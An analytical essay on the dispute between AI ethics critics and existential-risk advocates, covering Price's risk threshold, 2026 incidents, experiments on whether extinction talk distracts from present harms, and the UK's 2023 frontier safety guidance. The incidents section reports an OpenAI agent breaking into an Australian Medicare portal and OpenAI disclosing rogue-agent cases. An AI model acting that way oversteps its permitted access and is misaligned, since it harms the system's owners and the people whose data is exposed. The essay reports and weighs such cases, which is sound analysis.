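In June 2023 the journal *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with "serious discussion about actual risks". They compared such stories to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They were claiming that talk of doom does damage,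 which goes further than saying that present harms matter more. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether such talk draws attention away from present harms.

Gebru and Torres took the argument further in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, which asked why building AGI had become a goal at all. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they read the writings of leading advocates, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and related movements. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They see transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings through technology, as the backbone of the group.

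They argue that transhumanism grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and that racist and ableist attitudes from that period survive among people who want to build AGI. In 2023, the pause letter had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had halted, and Gebru and colleagues had objected in a footnote that its harms were real and continuing.

The paper also explains why Gebru and Torres distrust people who fear AGI as much as they distrust people who welcome it. They call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because both make AGI seem like the most important project in history. In their view, this lets a company call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, likewise says that the language of safety helps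 such organisations "evade accountability".

This may explain a good deal about who funded early work on AGI, but it is a weaker argument against taking the risks seriously, because where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network doesn't depend on what its developers believe about colonizing space. Gebru and Torres also accept that not everyone working on AGI holds these views. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru said that neither Yoshua Bengio nor Geoffrey Hinton had belonged to the bundle before they began to warn about extinction. She attributed their change of mind largely to the people they spent time with, and mentioned Bengio's conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. That is possible, but they could also have changed their minds because of what the models had started to do.

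The paper's argument about testing bears much more directly on the lists. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres argue that undefined systems such as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a system with a specific purpose because they know the conditions in which people will use it. Nobody can write down every way people will use a general-purpose model, so no set of tests can cover them all. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* makes a related complaint, that neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a settled meaning.

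If this is right, it is a problem for any scheme that relies mainly on testing. Defenders can reply that dangerous-capability evaluations are only meant to detect particular dangerous abilities, so that a developer can hold back a model that has them. But these evaluations can't show that a model is safe, since it may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Gebru and Torres would rather have developers build well-defined systems for limited purposes. The lists leave out that option and are written on the assumption that companies will keep building general models. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides.

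### A small chance of a vast harm

The best-known reply to *Nature* came from the philosopher Huw Price. In *Nature and the machines*, Price and Connolly (2023) called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement". Price (2024) set out the principle behind the accusation in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

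If a harm of size L has probability p, the expected harm is p × L. If people think any expected harm above some level T deserves attention, they should attend to any harm whose probability exceeds T/L. That threshold falls as L rises. Emergency rooms and criminal courts decide who has to prove what by how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts guard against the opposite mistake, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

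Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, which Price treats as a crude upper limit on an acceptable chance of extinction. Even at that level, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 lives. By this standard, anyone dismissing the risk would have to be 99.99999% sure it is not real. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be anywhere near that sure, especially when leading computer scientists disagreed with them.

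A familiar objection to this sort of reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a large enough disaster makes any tiny probability matter, anyone can demand anything by describing one. Years before the pause letter, someone used similar reasoning with Gebru, arguing that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity made preventing it the most important task in the world, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this argument was ridiculous.

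Torres cites an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could exist in the future, against 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. Multiplying 10⁵⁸ by a probability as small as one in 10⁴⁰ still gives an expected 10¹⁸ lives, far more than the number of people alive today. No present harm could outweigh that in this calculation, even though nobody can tell a probability of one in 10⁴⁰ from zero.

Price's version avoids most of this problem because it is based on the people alive now. Price also replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". That is the right kind of answer, but the evidence for it is thin. Price cites a 2021 survey that its author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which gives no reassurance to a critic who suspects that people in the field listen only to each other. Saeri and colleagues' broader panel gave a roughly one-in-five chance of catastrophe,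 which is somewhat better evidence, although that figure was not for extinction.

The comparison with engineers is also imperfect. Price describes how engineers at a NASA contractor warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986, and managers overruled them. Those engineers had designed the part that failed, and their warning went against their employer's interests. The AI company heads who signed the extinction statement warned about a product and kept building it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if industry leaders believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Their decision to keep building is a reason to ask how much they believe the warning, though it doesn't show that the warning is false.

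That essay also raises the question of how much to spend on a risk, which Price's principle can't answer alone. A global priority should be urgent as well as important, and in May 2023 the world also faced a pandemic, a war that threatened to turn nuclear and a changing climate. A low bar for taking a risk seriously gives people a reason not to dismiss it, but how much to spend depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. If regulators know how to stop a company from underpaying data workers, and nobody knows how to make a future superintelligence safe, the next pound might do more good spent on wages. Or it might do more good spent on research, because that ignorance is dangerous. Price concludes, fairly mildly, that people should work on both kinds of risk together.

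Many of the practices on the lists leave less need to choose between addressing current harms and catastrophic risks. The PhD researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that tackling current problems with AI could also help prevent extinction. Incident reports are probably the clearest example. A report that a model has hurt someone helps the victim get redress and warns researchers about a fault that could be worse in a stronger model. Uuk and colleagues' panel thought incident reporting would work against every risk it was asked about, including discrimination. Outside audits can also serve both purposes if auditors are told to look for both kinds of harm. The overlap is only partial, since tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen and rules on pay for Kenyan data workers each address only one kind.

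### The record to late 2026

Critics often call the risks on these lists speculative, which can mean either that a harm has not happened yet or that there is no good evidence that it could. By late 2026, a risk could be speculative in one sense but not the other, and which senses applied varied a lot from one risk to another.

Hacking had become the least speculative risk. On 7 April 2026, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to a few major technology companies. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and wanted those companies to secure their software first. The 2023 lists were meant to produce decisions like this. The decision was also very good publicity, so critics who had complained about AI hype for years had reason to be suspicious.

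Outside evaluators found that much of the claim was true. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

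The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that, across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people may have found more because they were searching harder. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried the model, they found one minor flaw. Earlier AI tools had probably found most of the others.

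In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that early users of Mythos-like models still had to direct them and check their work. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well on some tests, had been released without causing a disaster. But according to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, treated AI-assisted attacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 and described real ones in 2026, including partly autonomous attacks by states. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reported that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making threats faster and more sophisticated.

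Some incidents involved a developer's own AI system. In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that in June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that officials were furious at having to wait months to hear about the breach. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worry inside the government as well. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

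Both sides can cite the Medicare breach. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities, including breaking into computer systems. Three years later a developer's own agent broke into a government's system, so the danger is not imaginary. But the Australians were angry at a company, rather than a digital mind, for taking so long to tell them. That is roughly how Gebru and colleagues thought people should respond when an AI system does damage.

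The evidence on biological weapons, the other standard example, is more favourable to the sceptics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with some safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

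The trial's negative result is not conclusive. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, and the figures are compatible with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were well out of date by the end of 2026.

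AI helped beginners much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The contrast gives some support to Gebru and Torres's doubts about testing. A developer who looked only at computer-based results could easily conclude that a model would greatly increase what a beginner can do in a laboratory, which apparently wasn't the case in the summer of 2025. In late 2026, a mass-casualty attack that depended on AI was still a forecast, though some evidence supported it.

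Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a service on which people talk to artificial companions, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users by the time it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits don't prove that a chatbot caused a death, but Gebru and colleagues had warned in 2023 about products that lead people to believe there is a sentient being behind the text. A test for hacking or weapons skills would not have detected that kind of danger.

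Unlike all of these, extinction has no track record. No incident up to late 2026 came close to it, and estimates of its probability still rest on expert judgment. The evidence for some of the early steps in the argument has grown since the pause letter. Models can now attack computer systems skilfully, and some agents have done things their developers had to report as misbehaviour. The later steps, in which an AI system gains enough power to resist correction and then uses it against everyone, are still a forecast.

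## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Nature*'s editors claimed that warnings about extinction do damage now, whatever happens later. Critics usually make this charge as the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harms. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to the pause letter helped to popularise it. By the end of 2023, people as different as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had made versions of it. Few of the people who made the claim offered evidence, and most of those who dismissed it offered none either.

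The hypothesis is that biased software and unfair dismissal get less attention now than they would have if nobody had warned about extinction. Whether attention to these harms has risen or fallen can't prove or disprove this, because it could have fallen for some other reason, or risen more slowly than it would have without the warnings.

It also matters whose attention is diverted. The public could worry less about discrimination, policymakers could spend less time on it, or funders and researchers could take their money and careers elsewhere. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about bias while the best graduate students all went into safety research. Buolamwini was mainly concerned about resources and legislators' attention, and Roytburg and Miller also mention talent. They call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fairness must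 wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic topic can crowd out duller ones. But talk of extinction could instead draw attention away from topics unrelated to AI, or make people more alert to AI's other dangers. All of these effects are plausible, so data are needed to tell which ones occur.

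### Five headlines and a control group

The best data on public opinion come from two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance and could not quietly change them to suit the results.

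Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not much in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

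As in a drug trial, assigning headlines at random should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and how much they already worry about AI. Any later difference too large to be luck must then come from the headlines. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

People who read the warnings rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June.

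| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
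| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so the adjusted figures set a stricter standard, as in the GovAI survey. Only the February result meets that standard, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis, since warnings about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

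The May result on impact is the exception. People who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. The drop did not reappear in the June experiment, which was run partly to check for it. The June p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is compatible with a slight drop but not with one as large as in May.

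The May and June estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the May sample was British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap. The article's title is therefore a little too confident, and so is the statement in its discussion that reading about existential risks "does not reduce concern for immediate harms". The results section is worded more carefully, reporting no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

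Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* fairly points out that this doesn't quite show greater concern about immediate harms, because some of them are already happening and anyone should rate those as more likely.

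The experiments provide only limited evidence on the wider argument because, by February 2024, everyone in the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five more headlines and has little bearing on the effect of the whole year's news. Participants also answered straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

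Rating scales also let participants score both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a minister has to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi did include some ranking questions in the first two experiments, and report that bias, misinformation and job losses remained people's top concerns even after the warnings.

The headlines were also milder than some of what people heard in 2023. *Whose Safety?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by digital intelligence is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". It also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Remarks like these encourage listeners to care less about present harms, whereas the headlines only warned of catastrophe.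 An experiment that used explicit comparisons could produce different results.

For the public, the simple version of the distraction hypothesis is close to refuted. Reading about extinction does not make people noticeably less worried about present harms, and it may make them slightly more worried. The effect of years of such coverage has not been tested.

Internet search data support the same conclusion, but much more weakly. In data from January 2022 to late 2023, Google searches for most of the best-known AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after extinction became a big story. In a simple statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, and with fewer for copyright. The model found no clear link for most other topics.

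The model assumes that nothing else drove these searches except general interest in AI, which is hard to believe in the year after ChatGPT came out. Copyright is also a huge subject that mostly has nothing to do with AI. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster during the same months, but people may have followed them to watch the argument about extinction, not because they had become interested in biased software.

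### Laws and official documents

Experiments in which people read a few headlines provide almost no evidence about how a legislature spends its time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the political version of the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. According to the argument, these effects together draw attention away from present harms.

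For each step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better than fear does. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Their main counterexamples to the claim that politicians get distracted are President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

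They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, a company that cleans its training data to remove bias may be spending effort that does nothing to reduce existential risk. Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute means they were not neutral. Their examples show that politicians can attend to both kinds of risk at once, but don't rule out that the same politicians would have done more about discrimination in a year without the extinction statement.

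Still, some of the people best placed to notice a loss of attention to present harms did not report one. Buolamwini described the executive order as "quite comprehensive" the same month she warned about legislators' attention. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, deepfakes and election interference.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, who responded to the Zurich experiments by admitting to having been wrong about distraction. Narayanan distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the influence of campaigning coalitions on policy. In Narayanan's view, distraction had not occurred in policy either, because since the executive order the safety and ethics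 camps had often benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate. This is one expert's impression, but it is telling because it contradicts Narayanan's earlier position.

The blog post also argues that AI ethics has made it harder to get a hearing about existential risk, because the Trump administration associated the word "safety" with AI ethics and came to dislike it. The post offers no data for this. The argument deserves the same scepticism as the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since both claim that advocacy for one set of concerns hurts the other.

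*Whose Safety?* sides with the critics, arguing that AI safety has shifted political attention from harms to the public towards catastrophic risk. It cites the laws on frontier models that California and New York adopted in 2025. Those laws are good evidence that catastrophic risk gained political attention, but showing distraction would require evidence that the two states would otherwise have passed laws on discrimination.

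In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document described measures against them in any detail. The table gives some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
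|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 19% |

Fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, the danger closest to the classic extinction story. More than twice as many mention discrimination, and those that do are more likely to propose something specific. Critics can point out that dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination, and that jobs and the environment hardly feature. Hung and colleagues have other explanations for those gaps, namely that questions about who gains and who loses are hard to agree on, and that general laws may already cover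 some of the harms. Their collection mostly leaves out laws not written for AI, so it would miss a civil rights statute that a rejected job applicant could use.

These counts are rough. MIT, whose researchers produced the classifications, warns that the language model tended to count documents as covering risks when they only used the language of governance. Hung and colleagues also pooled all six years. The obvious next step is to compare documents from before and after spring 2023, ideally alongside a country where extinction got less publicity.

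The strongest political claim, that present harms dropped off the American federal agenda, is wrong. The weaker claim, that they got less attention than they otherwise would have, is untested. Critics have a better case with the Bletchley Park summit, whose organisers deliberately put frontier risks first, but one summit's agenda can't show what governments did outside it.

### Grants

The evidence on funders is the thinnest of all, though money should be easier to track than attention. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations, meaning grants from 2023 or earlier. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave the League another $1.33 million over three years and DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten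 American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period.

The fear that ethics organisations would quickly lose their funding did not come true for these two. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and the August awards came only a few months after the pause letter. A handful of grants to well-known organisations is also weak evidence about how smaller groups fared.

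*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on that risk, about three times what the ten philanthropies promised together. This would be evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and a donor who wants to prevent extinction may have no interest in funding audits of hiring software. The funding version of the hypothesis is untested. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be one of the main things driving the two fields into open conflict, but they did not study it.

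### Papers and the people who write them

Research is better documented. *Whose Safety?* classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 with the help of a language model. The number of AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Growth was fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580, which fits the idea that the public argument of 2023 drew researchers into the field.

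As safety research grew, the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of the total stayed between 5% and 7%. At the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, against 6.4% for safety. *Whose Safety?* concludes that safety has come to overshadow ethics. That is reasonable as a description of their relative size, but on these figures safety mostly grew alongside ethics instead of replacing it.

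Most of the new safety papers were not about extinction. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, dangerous-capability evaluations, or biological risk. So even if safety research did draw people away from ethics, few of them moved to work on extinction risk.

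The figures depend on where one draws the line between safety and ethics. *Whose Safety?* defines safety narrowly and normally counts work on social bias in language models as ethics. The language model also classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone. When a second model repeated the classification, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's on which papers were really about safety or ethics, after correcting for chance.

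Researchers could also lose interest in present harms less visibly, by working in a community that never hears about them. Studies of collaboration and citation support the existence of a divide, but it is less absolute than the headline figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller, who found that most collaborations stay within one field, also measured how often chains of co-authors connect researchers across fields. Within five steps, chains connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, somewhat below the 21.5% expected when the field labels are shuffled at random.

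Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected authors connect the two fields, since 58% of the shortest paths between the fields run through the top 1% of authors. The figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this comes from how scientists collaborate in general. Among authors who had written at least two of the papers, about half used a mix of the two fields' vocabulary across their work.

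Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. They call this disengagement, which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't distinguish a refusal from a case where the other field isn't relevant. For example, someone writing about why an image classifier fails in fog has no particular reason to discuss police surveillance. Only 59 of the papers they scored seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems.

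A divide like this is compatible with distraction but doesn't demonstrate it. If few people move between the fields, safety probably didn't grow by recruiting established ethics researchers. It could still have attracted students who would otherwise have chosen ethics, or taken jobs and conference places that ethics would have filled. These studies didn't survey researchers on why they chose their subject or track new students over time. It is well supported that the two fields work largely apart. Ethics research has not shrunk at these conferences, but whether it would have grown faster without the talk of extinction is untested.

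## The UK guidance and the Bletchley Park summit

The Bletchley Park summit is the best example for critics who think that talk of extinction diverted governments from present harms. Five days earlier, the UK government had published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which covers a wider range of issues. The best-known protests that week were about the summit and did not mention this guidance, so their criticisms may not apply to it.

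### A menu of nine processes

Before the summit, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. Seven did, the same seven that had signed the White House commitments in July. The guidance was a companion to these policies, to help readers judge what a good one might contain. Six of its nine processes came from the July commitments, and the UK government added capability scaling, misuse monitoring and data audits. The full list is:

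- responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and what protections a more capable model will need
- model evaluations and red teaming
- reporting on models, incidents and risk assessments to governments, other developers, users and the public
- security controls, especially for model weights
- a way for outsiders to report flaws
- identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks
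- research on the risks of AI, including its effects on society
- monitoring and preventing misuse, for example with content filters, identity checks and account bans
- checks on training data for dangerous, private or biased material

The government did not recommend any particular combination of these processes. It called the document a snapshot, left companies to decide which ones applied to them, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. The government was writing for a handful of companies, not for firms that sold software for ranking job applicants, and it said capability scaling was not meant for less capable systems.

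Capability scaling connects the other processes. Before training a model, a company assesses its risks using evidence from earlier models, forecasts and outside experts. It then sets a risk threshold, defined by an outcome it wants to avoid, such as releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Nobody can observe that outcome before release, so the company translates it into specific test results, which should be clear enough that people with the same evidence would agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold. For cyberattacks, one such result might be that the model can break into a simulated office network without human help.

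Next, the company commits to protections for each threshold and decides when each protection must be ready. It might require better security before staff use the model, and content filters before the public gets access. The company runs its evaluations at planned points during and after training. If a result crosses a threshold, the company tells the government, adds the promised protections and assesses the remaining risk. If the protections aren't ready, it pauses training or restricts access. It reports to the government again before release.

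The government also suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that companies would act before a model reached the most worrying level. It accepted that tests could not yet reliably detect every risk, and wanted companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings too.

The scheme leaves the most important decision, how much risk other people should bear, to the company. The government suggested that companies consult outsiders about their thresholds and perhaps publish them, because the harm might fall on particular groups of people.

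### Tests for bias, and the people consulted

The UK guidance covered some present harms, so the charge that the 2023 lists ignored such harms does not fit it well. The government wanted companies to test for bias and discrimination, including a model's influence on decisions people make with it. It expected outside evaluators to include experts on fairness and psychological harm as well as catastrophic risk. It also wanted developers to require the organisations that deploy their models to run tests suited to their own circumstances, and to give those organisations the information they need to do so. This last request takes up two sentences of a 45-page document, but it is relevant to the technical objection critics were making at the time.

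The government thanked a fairly varied group for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions or suggesting practices. The group included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and four Oxford academics associated with the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. One of them, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, is a law professor who has written about management by algorithm. The government also thanked GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, which work on catastrophic risk. No trade union or civil liberties group appears in the acknowledgements.

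However, the organisations consulted did not necessarily endorse the guidance. The Ada Lovelace Institute signed a statement criticising the summit five days after the guidance came out. The acknowledgements don't show who suggested what, or which suggestions the drafters rejected.

The companies saw the text before publication as well. This made practical sense, since they were writing policies under the same nine headings and could point out anything unworkable. But the guidance was supposed to help the public judge those policies, so the companies got an early look at the standard they would be judged by. The document does not indicate whether they asked for changes.

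### The letter and the communique

On 30 October the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, released the open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, which it had organised with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and union federations from several continents. One of these federations, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, also signed.

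Tests of frontier models would do little about the letter's main examples, dismissal by algorithm and unfair loan profiling. A driver dismissed by a scoring system needs an explanation and someone to appeal to. The signatories also mentioned biometric surveillance and large technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal say in the work.

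Twelve organisations and individuals from civil society who attended the summit made a more detailed case on its first day, in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones that required independent testing, gave injured people a route to redress and let regulators punish offenders. Voluntary measures, they argued, had not worked. They had three priorities for any new international body:

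- It should examine AI in the settings where people use it, and ask whether AI is the right tool for the task at all.
- Its research should be independent of industry, because companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".
- It should not let the need for more research delay action on harms that are already well documented.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, was among the twelve, so these demands came at least partly from people who took catastrophic risk seriously.

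### Invitations

The complaint about invitations was partly right. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 academic and civil society bodies, compared with 40 from industry. The 46 include the Algorithmic Justice League and two organisations that signed the letter of protest, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. But many are universities, and several others specialise in catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety and GovAI. The list includes no trade unions, nor does it include Amnesty International or Liberty. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is fair, but some of the accompanying statements went too far in describing civil society as shut out.

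Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit, had attributed the short guest list to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Neither reason explains why such a short list included 40 industry bodies, half of them American according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), but no union.

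The government's other defence was that it had listened to many more people beforehand. Its summary of these discussions, in the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series, describes 24 events with hundreds of participants. Some of the events were held in partnership with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. Participants broadly agreed with the focus on frontier risks. They also raised bias, disinformation and job losses, and some wanted a "socio-technical" approach, which considers how AI and society affect each other.

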